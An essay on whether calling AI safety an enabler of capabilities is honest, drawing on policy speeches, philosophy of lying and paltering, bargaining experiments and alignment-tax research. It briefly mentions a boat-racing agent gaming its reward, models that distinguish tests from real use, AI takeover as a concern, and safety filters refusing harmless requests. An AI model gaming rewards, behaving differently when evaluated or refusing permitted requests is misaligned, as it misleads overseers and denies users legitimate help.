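# Whether It Is Honest to Say That AI Safety Serves Capabilities, Given What Safety Costs

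## The claim that safety serves capabilities

Governments, AI companies and safety advocates often say that safety makes AI useful rather than restraining it. Critics reply that safety work can reduce performance, take time and lose sales, and that people who leave this out mislead their audience. Speakers use the claim to mean at least four different things, and whether it is honest depends on which one they mean.

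AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from AI systems. These harms include biased decisions about welfare payments, a terrorist using a chatbot to design a pathogen, and systems escaping human control. The enabler frame is the message that safety work makes AI's capabilities and benefits possible and does not hold them back.

### Basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. Examples include writing computer code and translating a contract. Developers compare systems using benchmarks, which are standard tests on a fixed set of tasks, usually with a numerical score. The scores need careful interpretation because they depend heavily on which examples the test makers happened to choose.

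Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, within acceptable limits. Definitions differ, and scientists do not yet know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. Much current research therefore deals only with behaviour, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives its working definition as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". In *AI Safety Forum*, a 2026 speech in Sydney, Australia's assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, illustrated a failure of alignment with a 2016 experiment. OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with points for hitting targets along the course. The system never finished the race. It found a lagoon where it could circle for ever hitting targets, on fire and ramming other boats, and it outscored every human player.

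Developers first train a modern model on a very large body of data, then refine it in a stage called post-training. Safety training happens in this second stage, when developers teach the model, for example, to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. A safeguard is a control that limits harm whatever the model has learned, such as a filter that screens users' questions or a rule about who gets access. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such measures can make a system more costly, and researchers call the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one the alignment tax.

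### The charge that safety is a brake

People who say that safety enables AI progress are answering the accusation that it holds progress back. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance complained of "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that restrictions would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) treats that speech as part of a wider turn away from safety and traces the turn through documents of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies.

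In 2023, G7 leaders began talks called the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct that called on developers to test their systems for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves. In June 2025 the leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity, and Kraus found no use of the word "safety" in it. The word "safe" appears in the name of an action plan from the year before (G7, 2025). The closest the statement comes to discussing safety is in an annex for small businesses, under the heading "Unlock AI opportunity through trust-building", which presents trust as a way to reassure customers and open markets.

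Kraus attributes the change mainly to the Trump administration, but also to rivalry with China, pressure from industry and AI's growing record of success. Trump cannot be the whole explanation, because France had turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before his election, when it had a promising startup, Mistral, to protect. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

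Kraus's account fits 2025 better than the end of 2026. At Evian in June 2026, the G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's "emerging opportunities and potential risks" (*Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*, 2026). They also agreed on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans have to remain in control of the technology. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) lists four principles, starting with human control at every level and ending with getting the most benefit from AI.

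### The reply

Officials were already saying that safety enables innovation before the turn to prosperity. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening* of an international network of AI safety institutes, in late 2024, the US commerce secretary promised that the institutes' work would not stifle innovation: "Safety breeds trust, which speeds adoption and leads to more innovation." Charlton said more bluntly in 2026 that "safety is not the brake on the AI opportunity – it is the enabler".

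*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) made the case at greater length. "Global Majority" means the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, where most people live. The paper addresses the objection that a country that puts safety first may adopt AI later and miss part of its economic benefit. It answers that safety and security are conditions for sustainable innovation, using past technologies as evidence. The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, its example of a project that ignored local risks, cost over $2 billion and never operated. M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-money service, won users because its security and institutional backing reassured them. A ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies in 2022 cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP.

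These cases support some of the argument. Bataan and Costa Rica show that neglecting safety or security can be ruinous, but neither shows what adequate protection would have cost, or that spending on AI safety in particular would prevent similar losses. Another of their figures contains an error. They put the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at 10% of GDP, "or $4.12 billion", but the continent's output was more than $2.5 trillion, so $4.12 billion is under 0.2% of it. M-PESA supports their argument best, though people who hand over their savings already want security. A filter that blocks strangers' questions about pathogens does much less for the customer who pays for the chatbot.

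Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, defends safety advocates on other grounds. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) describes them as early adopters who like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff, which does not fit critics' frequent portrayal of them as opposed to technology or unable to bear risk. She prefers Virginia Postrel's distinction, from the 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, between "dynamism", a world of constant experiment and competition, and "stasis", a world that values stability and control. She considers some safety proposals stasist, including the 2023 push to license the training of the most advanced models and the assumption that it would be better to have fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one. Yet AI that took over, or that let a few people seize power, would end dynamism too.

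In her essay, Toner rebuts a charge about motives and does not claim that safety speeds AI up. A person can be enthusiastic about technology and still favour a policy that slows it, so her rebuttal leaves open whether safety slows AI down. The claim that safety enables capabilities is about effects, so it needs evidence.

### Four versions of the claim

The capability version is the claim that some safety properties, such as reliability, are themselves capabilities. An example is "A model that makes up fewer facts is a better model." How broadly the claim applies depends on what the speaker means by "alignment." *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of the word. One is task reliability, in which an aligned system does what people want and anything short of the most competent output counts as misalignment. In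 that sense, the capability version is true almost by definition, and the failure of the boat in the lagoon was a lack of racing ability.

Another meaning is social judiciousness, under which a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends. A recommender that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished may still be misaligned in this sense. The remaining meaning is takeover avoidance, which concerns powerful systems that pursue undesirable ends in the real world. This danger grows as systems become more competent. Jha and colleagues point out that people worried about takeover may object even to work that stops models from inventing facts, unless specific countermeasures accompany it, because the work makes the models more capable. Evidence that reliability is a capability therefore does not show that every kind of safety is one.

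The precondition version is that AI's large benefits will not arrive, or will not last, unless AI is made safe. A typical example is "Hospitals will never rely on AI that they cannot trust." Bengio and colleagues write that "risks must be effectively managed" to realise the full potential of AI systems, since misuse and malfunctions erode trust and impede adoption. Ninety countries, including the United States and China, endorsed similar language in the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, which calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits".

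Safety can be expensive even when it serves capabilities. Brakes are part of what lets cars go fast, since a car without them could do little more than crawl, but they also cost money, add weight and work by slowing the car down. Charlton compares AI safety to the airworthiness certificate every aircraft needs before it flies. There would hardly be a mass market in air travel without certification, but certifying a new airliner takes years and a great deal of money. The cost of AI safety is harder to estimate, because aircraft inspectors have settled tests, while AI models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

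Some speakers openly accept the cost. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, starts from the premise that the UK must spread AI through its economy and that this "will not happen if AI is not trusted". It lists ten gaps in British law and policy, including the lack of powers to halt a deployment and the lack of any duty to produce evidence of safety before release. A company that had to wait for such evidence would bear a cost, even if the country benefited. Raimondo said in the same speech as her line about trust that a system should not be released if nobody can certify it as safe.

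The commercial version of the claim is that a company that spends on safety will earn the money back. The argument from trust only partly supports this. Trust in AI is largely shared, so one company's careful testing may reassure the public about its rivals' products too, and one company's accident may frighten customers away from all of them. Each company therefore has a stronger reason to want a safe industry than to pay for one. Charlton promises that nations which build safety in from the start will "capture the prize", but a country can benefit without the company that did the testing earning its money back.

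The strongest version of the claim, the no-cost version, is that safety need not make a model weaker, slower to release or harder to sell. Hardly anyone defends it in those words, but arguments for the precondition version can end up implying it. In *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, a conference abstract, Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) describe safety and security as prerequisites for development, call the trade-off with innovation a "false dichotomy", and conclude that safety and security "are not trade-offs for development". They may mean that the benefits outweigh the sacrifices in the long run, but taken literally, their conclusion means that a country gives up nothing. Yet they also stress how scarce resources are in these countries, and recommend spending some of them on laws, agencies and trained staff.

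None of the four versions implies another, because each can be true while the other three are false. The table gives an invented case of this for each version. Each case assumes that the measure it describes is the only safety work being done.

| Version | A case in which it alone is true |
|---|---|
| Capability | A model learns to make up fewer facts. The extra training delays its release and customers will not pay more for it. AI's benefits would have arrived anyway, because users check the output. |
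| Precondition | The public will not accept AI without outside inspection. Inspection takes months, adds nothing to what a model can do, and costs the company that pays for it more than its share of the gain. |
| Commercial | A company holds a product back for testing, and its reputation for caution later wins more business than the delay lost. The model can do nothing new, and rivals would have delivered AI's benefits in any case. |
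| No-cost | A filter blocks a rare kind of misuse and no ordinary user notices it. It adds no ability and wins no customers, and the misuse was too rare to threaten AI's benefits. |

All four versions could be true together for some kinds of safety work. The dispute is over whether a speaker who has grounds for one version leaves listeners believing another. Charlton's speech has material for both sides. Shortly before calling safety the enabler, he acknowledged a trade-off between regulation and innovation, telling his audience that it "is smaller than you might think". His reasons, low public trust and AI's spread into every hospital and classroom, support the precondition version. But a listener who remembers only that safety is not the brake could easily believe the no-cost version, for which Charlton had offered no evidence.

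## What would make the claim dishonest

Philosophers distinguish several ways a speaker can be dishonest. The distinctions matter here because someone can say "safety enables AI's benefits" without lying and still deceive people.

### Lying, misleading, omission and bullshit

Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional one, that a person lies by telling someone something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. On this definition, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on the facts. Someone who sincerely tells a minister that safety testing never delays a product is not lying, even if testing delays most products.

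Some philosophers don't think lying requires an intention to deceive. Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language, holds that people lie when they say what they believe to be false in a setting where they vouch for its truth. A review of her book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes her case of a frightened witness who denies having seen a murder, although everyone in court knows from video footage that he saw it. He cannot hope to fool anyone, but most people would still call his statement a lie.

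A speaker can also deceive with the truth. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, Saul (2021) gives the example of someone who knows little about statistics but wants to impress an audience. She lies if she says "I'm an expert on statistics", but misleads if she truthfully says that she has appeared on a United Nations statistical panel, hoping that people will take her for an expert. Researchers also call this paltering. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary had a date with Valentino the night before, but she answers, truthfully, that he has been ill for two weeks.

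The philosopher Paul Grice explained how a true statement can convey something false. Listeners assume that speakers are cooperating with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* lists the maxims they expect speakers to follow, such as being truthful, relevant and as informative as the conversation requires. A driver who says he is low on petrol and is told there is a station around the corner will assume it is open, because the remark would otherwise be useless to him. Grice called this kind of unspoken message an implicature. In his best-known example, a reference letter praises only a student's English and attendance, so any reader will infer that the student is weak. In the version in Barber's *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (2019), every word of the letter is true, but the professor is trying to push a brilliant student out of academia.

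A minister can be misled in the same way if she asks how much a testing requirement would slow companies down and her adviser replies, "Safety is what makes people trust AI." If she assumes he is answering her question, she will conclude that the delay is too small to mention. If she had asked why the public distrusts AI, she would have inferred nothing about delay from the same reply.

Deception by omission means letting someone acquire or keep a false belief that one could have corrected. For instance, an employee lets a friend believe a news story that the head of her company resigned for health reasons, when she knows he was forced out for mismanaging funds. Philosophers disagree about whether merely keeping someone from learning a truth is deception. Those who think it isn't point out that a person can be ignorant without being mistaken. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia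 is, unlike someone who thinks it is Riga, has made no error.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt identified another fault in *On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988). Liars pay attention to the truth because they want to lead people away from it, but bullshitters do not care what is true. *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* (Reitsma, 2025) quotes Frankfurt's account of the essence of bullshit, an "indifference to how things really are", and his view that it is a greater enemy of the truth than lying. Bullshit can be true by luck, but The New Republic's *On Bullshit* adds that the bullshitter still deceives people about his own indifference, which he has to hide. A press officer who writes "safety powers innovation" because it sounds good, without asking whether it is true, is bullshitting even if it is true.

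Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading someone is, other things being equal, no better than lying to them, though many people feel it is less bad. She concludes that outside a few special settings, a person who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. One defence of the common view is that misled listeners share the responsibility because they drew the false conclusion themselves. Saul answers that a mugger is no less guilty when his victim has walked through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on show. The reviewer of her book finds the comparison unsettling, because a misled listener has to form the belief, while the victim of a mugging need do nothing. But a listener who draws the conclusion the speaker planned is only doing what cooperative listeners always do.

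Barber thinks both sides have been arguing over the wrong distinction. On his account, speakers are dishonest when they express something they know is untrue, whether they state it or only suggest it. The false reference letter is therefore dishonest. Someone who leaves packed luggage by the front door to make the neighbours think he is going away is deceptive but not dishonest, because he has not communicated anything. So a speaker who says that safety enables AI can be dishonest even when the sentence is true, if he meant the audience to understand something he knows is untrue.

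### When emphasis becomes deception

No speaker can mention everything, and under Grice's maxims people should also say no more than the conversation requires. Nobody accuses a doctor of hiding side effects when she tells a patient that a vaccine prevents measles but doesn't mention that it can make the arm sore. Choosing an emphasis may leave people unaware of some facts without giving them false beliefs. Someone who hears only that testing raises public trust can still ask what testing costs.

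Withholding a fact becomes deceptive when it leads the listener to a false conclusion, according to the philosopher quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*. For the claim that safety enables AI's benefits, three conditions together bring that about:

- The speaker knows of a material cost, meaning one large enough to change a reasonable person's decision.
- The audience needs to know about that cost for a decision it is making.
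- The wording leads the audience to believe that there is no such cost.

A speaker who knows of no material cost may be wrong or careless, but isn't hiding anything. An audience with no decision to make loses little by not hearing about costs, so a museum guide can tell schoolchildren that safety makes AI useful without mentioning them. A legislator voting on a testing requirement loses more if the costs are left out.

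The wording is the hardest condition to judge. A speaker who says "safety is worth what it costs" admits a trade-off, unlike one who says "there is no trade-off". "Safety is not the brake" lies between them, and its effect depends on what the audience has asked and what else the speaker has said. Charlton admits a trade-off, which counts in his favour.

Speakers are not responsible for everything that people infer from their words. In one of Barber's examples, a woman tells a colleague that the host of a party is extremely wealthy, meaning to suggest that the party will be lavish. If the colleague also concludes that the host has a diversified investment portfolio, she is not responsible for that. Nor did a speaker who said that safety enables AI's benefits suggest that AI will cure cancer within a year, even if a listener decides that it will. But a listener who asked about costs, got the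 same sentence in reply, and concluded that there were none has understood the reply as anyone would.

These conditions do not mention intention. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for intentional acts, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not. A speaker who does not notice that her words have created a false belief therefore misleads people without deceiving them. Once she notices, she can correct it in a few words: "Safety makes these benefits possible, though testing will delay this model by three months." If she lets the false belief stand instead, she is deceiving her audience by omission.

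Bullshit needs a separate test, because the bullshitter may not know whether safety has a cost. The test is whether the speaker would have made the same claim if the evidence had pointed the other way.

### How people judge a misleading truth

People who palter, meaning they mislead others with true statements, tend to judge themselves more favorably than the people they mislead do. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on this, most of them about bargaining. In one pilot, 52% of 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School said that they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said the same of outright lying. Asked how they saw themselves at those times, 32% considered their palters honest, and 5% considered their lies honest.

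The executives' survey calls for some caution. Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Three of her four co-authors report in Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of where the paper's data came from, that she helped collect data for this survey and for none of the paper's other studies. The fourth does not know whether she helped collect any of the data.

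An online experiment with 550 people tested whether they would give up money to avoid an outright lie. Each imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. One group could tell the truth or lie that the car had never had any. The other could tell the truth or palter (mislead with true statements) by replying that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before at −5°F. Telling the truth gave a 30% chance of a one-dollar bonus, paltering 60% and lying 80%. Although lying paid best, 55% of the people who could lie did so, compared with 71% of those who could palter. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the palter 4.05 for ethics and the lie 2.12.

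Rogers and colleagues then had 80 students sell an imaginary property face to face. Each student's buyer was secretly working for the researchers. The buyer planned to develop the land commercially, which made it far more valuable. When the seller asked about this plan, the buyer told the truth, lied that the plan was for housing, or paltered by saying, for example, "We have only ever developed residential property before." After the deal, the researchers revealed the buyer's real plan and asked the sellers to rate the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7.

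| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Lowest price sellers would accept | Honesty rating after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.46 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million | 2.32 |

Paltering fooled nearly as many sellers as lying and saved the buyer about as much money. After the sellers learned the truth, they did not judge the palterer significantly more honest than the liar, and their desire to deal with either again fell by about two points on a seven-point scale. In a later online study with 155 people, those who learned that a buyer had paltered to them judged the answer about as unethical as a lie.

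Two more experiments compared how the two sides judged the same conduct. In one, 258 people imagined either selling a car with a palter or buying one because of it. The sellers rated themselves 3.42 out of 7 for ethics, and the buyers rated them 2.49. The instructions may explain part of this gap. The researchers told buyers that the seller had knowingly withheld the facts "while actively creating the opposite impression", but told sellers only that the buyer had left without knowing about the car's problems.

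The other experiment used 98 pairs of people, who negotiated over the property in an online chat. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, and their sellers, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8. Buyers told to be honest also rated themselves as more honest (6.1) than their sellers did (4.6). The gap was wider for palterers, but the difference between the gaps was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.081). Sellers had some reason to doubt the "honest" buyers, since a fifth of those buyers paltered despite their instructions.

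So there is good evidence that listeners resent a palter once they discover it, but it is less certain how much of the disagreement between the two sides is specific to paltering. All of these people were bargaining over a price, where one side's gain was the other's loss, whereas an official who tells voters that safety enables innovation may want the same thing they want. The official and the voters could still disagree in the same way afterwards, with the official remembering that every sentence was true and the voters remembering what they had believed.

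In a last experiment, 255 people judged paltering less ethical when it answered a direct question. People who imagined misleading a buyer about a car's engine rated themselves 2.74 for ethics if the buyer had asked about the engine, and 3.41 if the buyer had only remarked that it probably had problems. By that standard, "safety is the enabler" is easier to excuse in a speech than in reply to "What will it cost?"

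### Three speakers

Suppose a parliamentary committee is deciding whether to require AI companies to have outsiders test their models before release. Three witnesses tell it that safety enables AI's benefits. The committee needs to know what testing costs, so the witnesses' honesty depends on what they know and how they word the claim.

The researcher is not lying, because she has studied hospitals and believes they will not use AI that nobody has checked. If she has never looked into the drawbacks of testing, she is not concealing them either, although an expert witness who speaks confidently about a policy ought to have looked. If she knows that testing will delay models for months, she can still open with the case for trust and discuss the delay later. But if a member then asks about delay and she answers by repeating that safety is an enabler, she misleads the committee. Her sincerity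 about the benefits is no defence, because she has left the committee with a false belief about the delay.

The company probably knows how much its safeguards delay and limit the model, since it can measure how many weeks testing took and how often a filter refuses a harmless request, but the representative trying to sell the model may not. The fair test is what the company as a whole knows, because otherwise it could stay honest by keeping its representatives ignorant. If the company has the figures and its representative suggests to the committee that there is nothing to report, the company is deceiving the committee, whatever the representative believes. The slogan is bullshit if nobody at the company has checked whether it is true and nobody cares.

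Customers also make decisions based on what a company tells them. A hospital might ask whether the filter blocks legitimate questions about drug overdoses. Replying "Our customers choose us because we take safety seriously" would avoid the question, even if it were true. A company should also explain itself if it tells customers that its safeguards have no downsides for them but tells legislators that safety rules would severely damage its business. Both statements can be true if its voluntary measures are much less burdensome than the proposed rules, but then it should say so.

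An advocate might privately want a pause in the development of more capable AI, but say that safety serves capabilities because that message persuades more people. That alone does not make her dishonest. She may believe that AI's benefits will not last unless it is safe, and that a pause is the surest way to make it safe. People often have several true arguments and choose the one their listeners will like best. A cycling campaigner who cares mostly about the climate can talk to a city council about traffic jams.

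Her difficulty is that she knows a pause would obviously set capabilities back a great deal. While the committee is considering only a testing requirement, it mainly needs to know the cost of testing, and she can answer honestly without volunteering her further hopes. But if a member asks whether she wants to slow AI down, replying that "safety is the enabler" would be a palter. She also misleads the committee if she poses as someone who wants faster progress, since members will use that to judge her advice. And if she would keep using the message after learning it was false, because it still worked, she is bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

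So the advocate runs a greater risk than the researcher, although they use the same words and may both believe them. If her private view comes out, she is also likely to do more damage to others, because a committee that has come to suspect "enabler" is a cover for "pause" may stop believing the researcher too.

### The objection that all advocacy selects

An advocate could answer that this standard is too strict, because advocacy consists of choosing what to say. Listeners know that barristers do not argue the other side's case and that advertisements do not list a product's faults, and they make allowances. If opponents of safety rules are loudly describing the costs, supporters may reasonably spend their time on the benefits.

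American law partly adopts this view. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked a witness whether he had ever held a Swiss bank account. The witness replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, but did not mention that he had once had one himself. The court held, in effect, that a witness need only avoid explicit falsehoods and that lawyers must catch misleading answers by asking further questions. Barber calls this "a peculiar concession". He argues that honesty matters most between opponents, who cannot rely on each other's goodwill, and that a court could require honest testimony even though some dishonesty would be hard to prove.

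Another version of the defence holds that in some settings, speakers do not promise to tell the truth. The philosopher Thomas Carson imagines two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits, each knowing that the other does the same. On his account, neither is lying when he says "That is the highest I can go", because neither is vouching for its truth. By the same reasoning, nobody should take a corporate slogan about safety as a promise that it is true.

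The objection is right about listeners who do make allowances. A journalist who assumes that every company exaggerates will not conclude that safety involves no trade-offs, so the wording has not misled her. But making allowances only helps if the listener can find the missing facts elsewhere. In a trial, the other side has seen the evidence and can cross-examine witnesses. With AI, the company that built a model may be the only one that knows how much a safeguard slowed it down, and its critics may have no figures of their own.

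Not everyone who makes the claim speaks as an advocate. Listeners expect a barrister to be partial, but they expect a government scientist to tell them what she knows, so a person who gains trust by speaking as a neutral expert cannot then leave things out as a barrister may. Even an advocate, who can choose which true arguments to make, must not give a false impression when someone asks about the costs.

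### Whether admitting costs ruins the message

Being honest about the drawbacks of safety might still make its advocates less persuasive. Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions the case against its position as well as the case for it. A speaker can just mention the opposing case or also answer it, as in "Testing will delay some products by a few months, and we think that is worth it, because hospitals will not buy what nobody has tested."

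Admitting that safety can slow AI down carries a risk. An audience that had never thought about delay may now worry about it, and an opponent can quote the admission and drop the rest of the sentence. But the admission also gives people a reason to believe the speaker about other things, and it lets her answer the objection before an opponent raises it. The risk is smaller when the audience has already heard the objection, as anyone who followed Vance's speech in Paris has. People who already suspect that safety slows AI down will notice if an advocate avoids the subject.

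The bargaining experiments give a rough idea of what candour costs in the short run. In the face-to-face sales, sellers who heard the truth held out for about $7 million more than those who heard a palter, so buyers had good reason to mislead. Paltering helped less in the online negotiations. Buyers told to palter made 16% more profit when they reached a deal, but 15% of their negotiations collapsed, compared with 2% for buyers told to be honest. Counting the failures, the two groups earned almost the same ($10.6 million and $10.5 million in the game's money). These figures also leave out the trust that palterers lose if they are discovered. Someone making a single deal with a stranger might not care about that, but safety advocates deal with the same ministers, journalists and companies for years.

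The airline industry seems to offer the opposite lesson. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, reports that airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising. She cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make readers think of a crash. Airlines still discuss safety in the briefings they must give before take-off, but many have turned even those into songs and short films.

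Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s when, during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats, it ran a campaign to reassure passengers that it was safe. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Gioino thinks Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is making a similar mistake by constantly linking his company with safety, which implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe. She points to polls that show wide distrust of AI, including one in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted it only rarely or sometimes.

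The polls do not show that talk of safety caused the distrust. Amodei blames it on the industry's failure so far to deliver enough of its promised benefits, such as cures for diseases. He has also said that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers, who may respond differently from the general public. The Pan Am case is also weak evidence, because the bombing would have hurt the airline regardless of its advertising.

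If Gioino is right, the enabler frame has a problem whether or not the speaker admits the costs. "Safety is what makes AI useful" opens with the worrying word, as Pan Am did. An airline would solve this by advertising the destination and leaving safety to the engineers.

Airlines can honestly leave safety out of their advertisements because regulators certify the aircraft and investigators publish reports on crashes, so passengers do not need an advertisement to tell them whether a plane is fit to fly. Passengers also pay for the inspections through their tickets, and they see the price before they buy. A hospital choosing an AI model has much less to go on. If the company does not mention what its safeguards prevent or what they cost, the hospital may have no one else to ask.

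## What an alignment tax is and whether it can be negative

A speaker who wants to be open about what safety costs first has to decide what to count. Researchers call these costs the alignment tax, but they disagree about which ones to include and which unaligned system to compare the aligned one with. They can therefore disagree about whether the same safety training imposes a tax or brings a net benefit.

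### From delay to lost performance

The idea started as a claim about time. In *Aligning adds time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner to build a superintelligence. The other hurries where it can, but takes enough care to have a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned system. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. It would therefore take at least three years if the careless project took two, and at least twelve if the careless project took ten.

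His evidence came mostly from other kinds of engineering. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the cost per line. Rockets would be far cheaper to design if explosions were acceptable. Surgeons could work much faster if their patients were large plants and it were acceptable to kill a tenth of them. With AI, he expected the people who approve a system's major decisions to become a bottleneck, and a careful team to stop and investigate surprises that a careless one would patch over. These are analogies and guesses rather than measurements, and they concern superintelligence, so his 50% does not apply to a company that adds safety training to a chatbot.

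Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took up the idea in a 2019 talk and credited Yudkowsky with it. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists the talk as the first recorded use of the term and quotes his description of the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano was thinking of a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent. His overview slide, posted in *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019), divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment that the tax appears only under alignment. Work that makes a model more reliable at its tasks belongs under competence in this division, so a company can show that such work improves its product without showing anything about the tax Christiano had in mind.

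Two years later, Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used the term mainly for lost performance. It described the worry that aligned models may be weaker than "raw or unaligned models". That part of the paper was headed "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", because showing models examples of a polite, helpful assistant made small ones worse at writing code but large ones better. The paper also warned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance. Its definition of an aligned model made bonuses more likely, since it required the model to be helpful as well as honest and harmless, and training a model to be more helpful should make it more useful.

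### Paying the tax or reducing it

The entry on the alignment tax at LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, describes two extreme cases. In the "No Tax" case, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. In the "Max Tax" case, aligning the system destroys all its performance, so people must choose between an unaligned system and none. According to the entry, the truth probably lies in between.

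The argument about the no-tax case holds only if every part of the tax is zero. The same entry counts developers' time and extra computing as parts of the tax, but describes the extremes by performance alone. An aligned model could lose no performance and still reach the market six months late, which would give a company in a race a strong reason to skip the alignment work. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a company that has had an embarrassing failure may wish it had taken precautions, but beforehand it is more aware that a faster rival might beat it or that the precautions might prove unnecessary.

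Christiano distinguished between paying the alignment tax and reducing it. According to an EA Forum entry, paying it can mean persuading individual companies or governments to accept the tax, or helping groups of them coordinate to accept it together. Reducing it means either advancing the kinds of AI that are easiest to align or making other kinds easier to align.

The enabler frame mainly affects willingness to pay the alignment tax, since a message cannot reduce the tax itself, although it may attract money to research that does. The precondition version gives people a reason to pay, while the commercial version is a claim that a company will recover what it spends. The capability version implies that the tax is smaller than it looks, and the no-cost version implies that there is no tax, as if the work of reducing it were already finished. A minister who supports a testing rule because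 she thinks it is free has not agreed to pay for it, and she may drop the rule when the first product is late.

### Leike's three taxes

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike (2022), who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, separates three kinds of alignment tax that people often treat as one. A performance tax is how much worse an aligned model does at some task than the unaligned model it came from. A development tax is what the developer spends on alignment, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a newly trained model into one aligned enough to release.

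His examples came from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. He guessed that the development tax was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Developing InstructGPT took about nine months, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a good model in three by reusing data and code. He did not expect such savings to last, because people would struggle to judge the work of more capable models, and developers would then need new training methods.

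A method can do well on one of these taxes and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, which similarly distinguishes performance, cost and date, discusses training the best available models to have human values. Its author expected such models to perform very well at a reasonable cost, but to take longer to get right than other approaches. Development taxes also affect which methods companies adopt, so *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both lost capability and complexity as part of the safety tax. It proposes adding artificial documents to the data a model learns from, which needs no new algorithm, so developers can fit it into their existing training.

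Researchers have usually measured the performance tax as a drop in benchmark scores. Leike prefers to measure it as the percentage of extra compute the aligned model needs to recover its lost performance, because that translates more directly into money. Suppose a model answers each question once before safety training, but afterward can match its old performance only by answering each question twice and keeping the better answer (best-of-2). It now needs twice the compute, so the tax is 100%.

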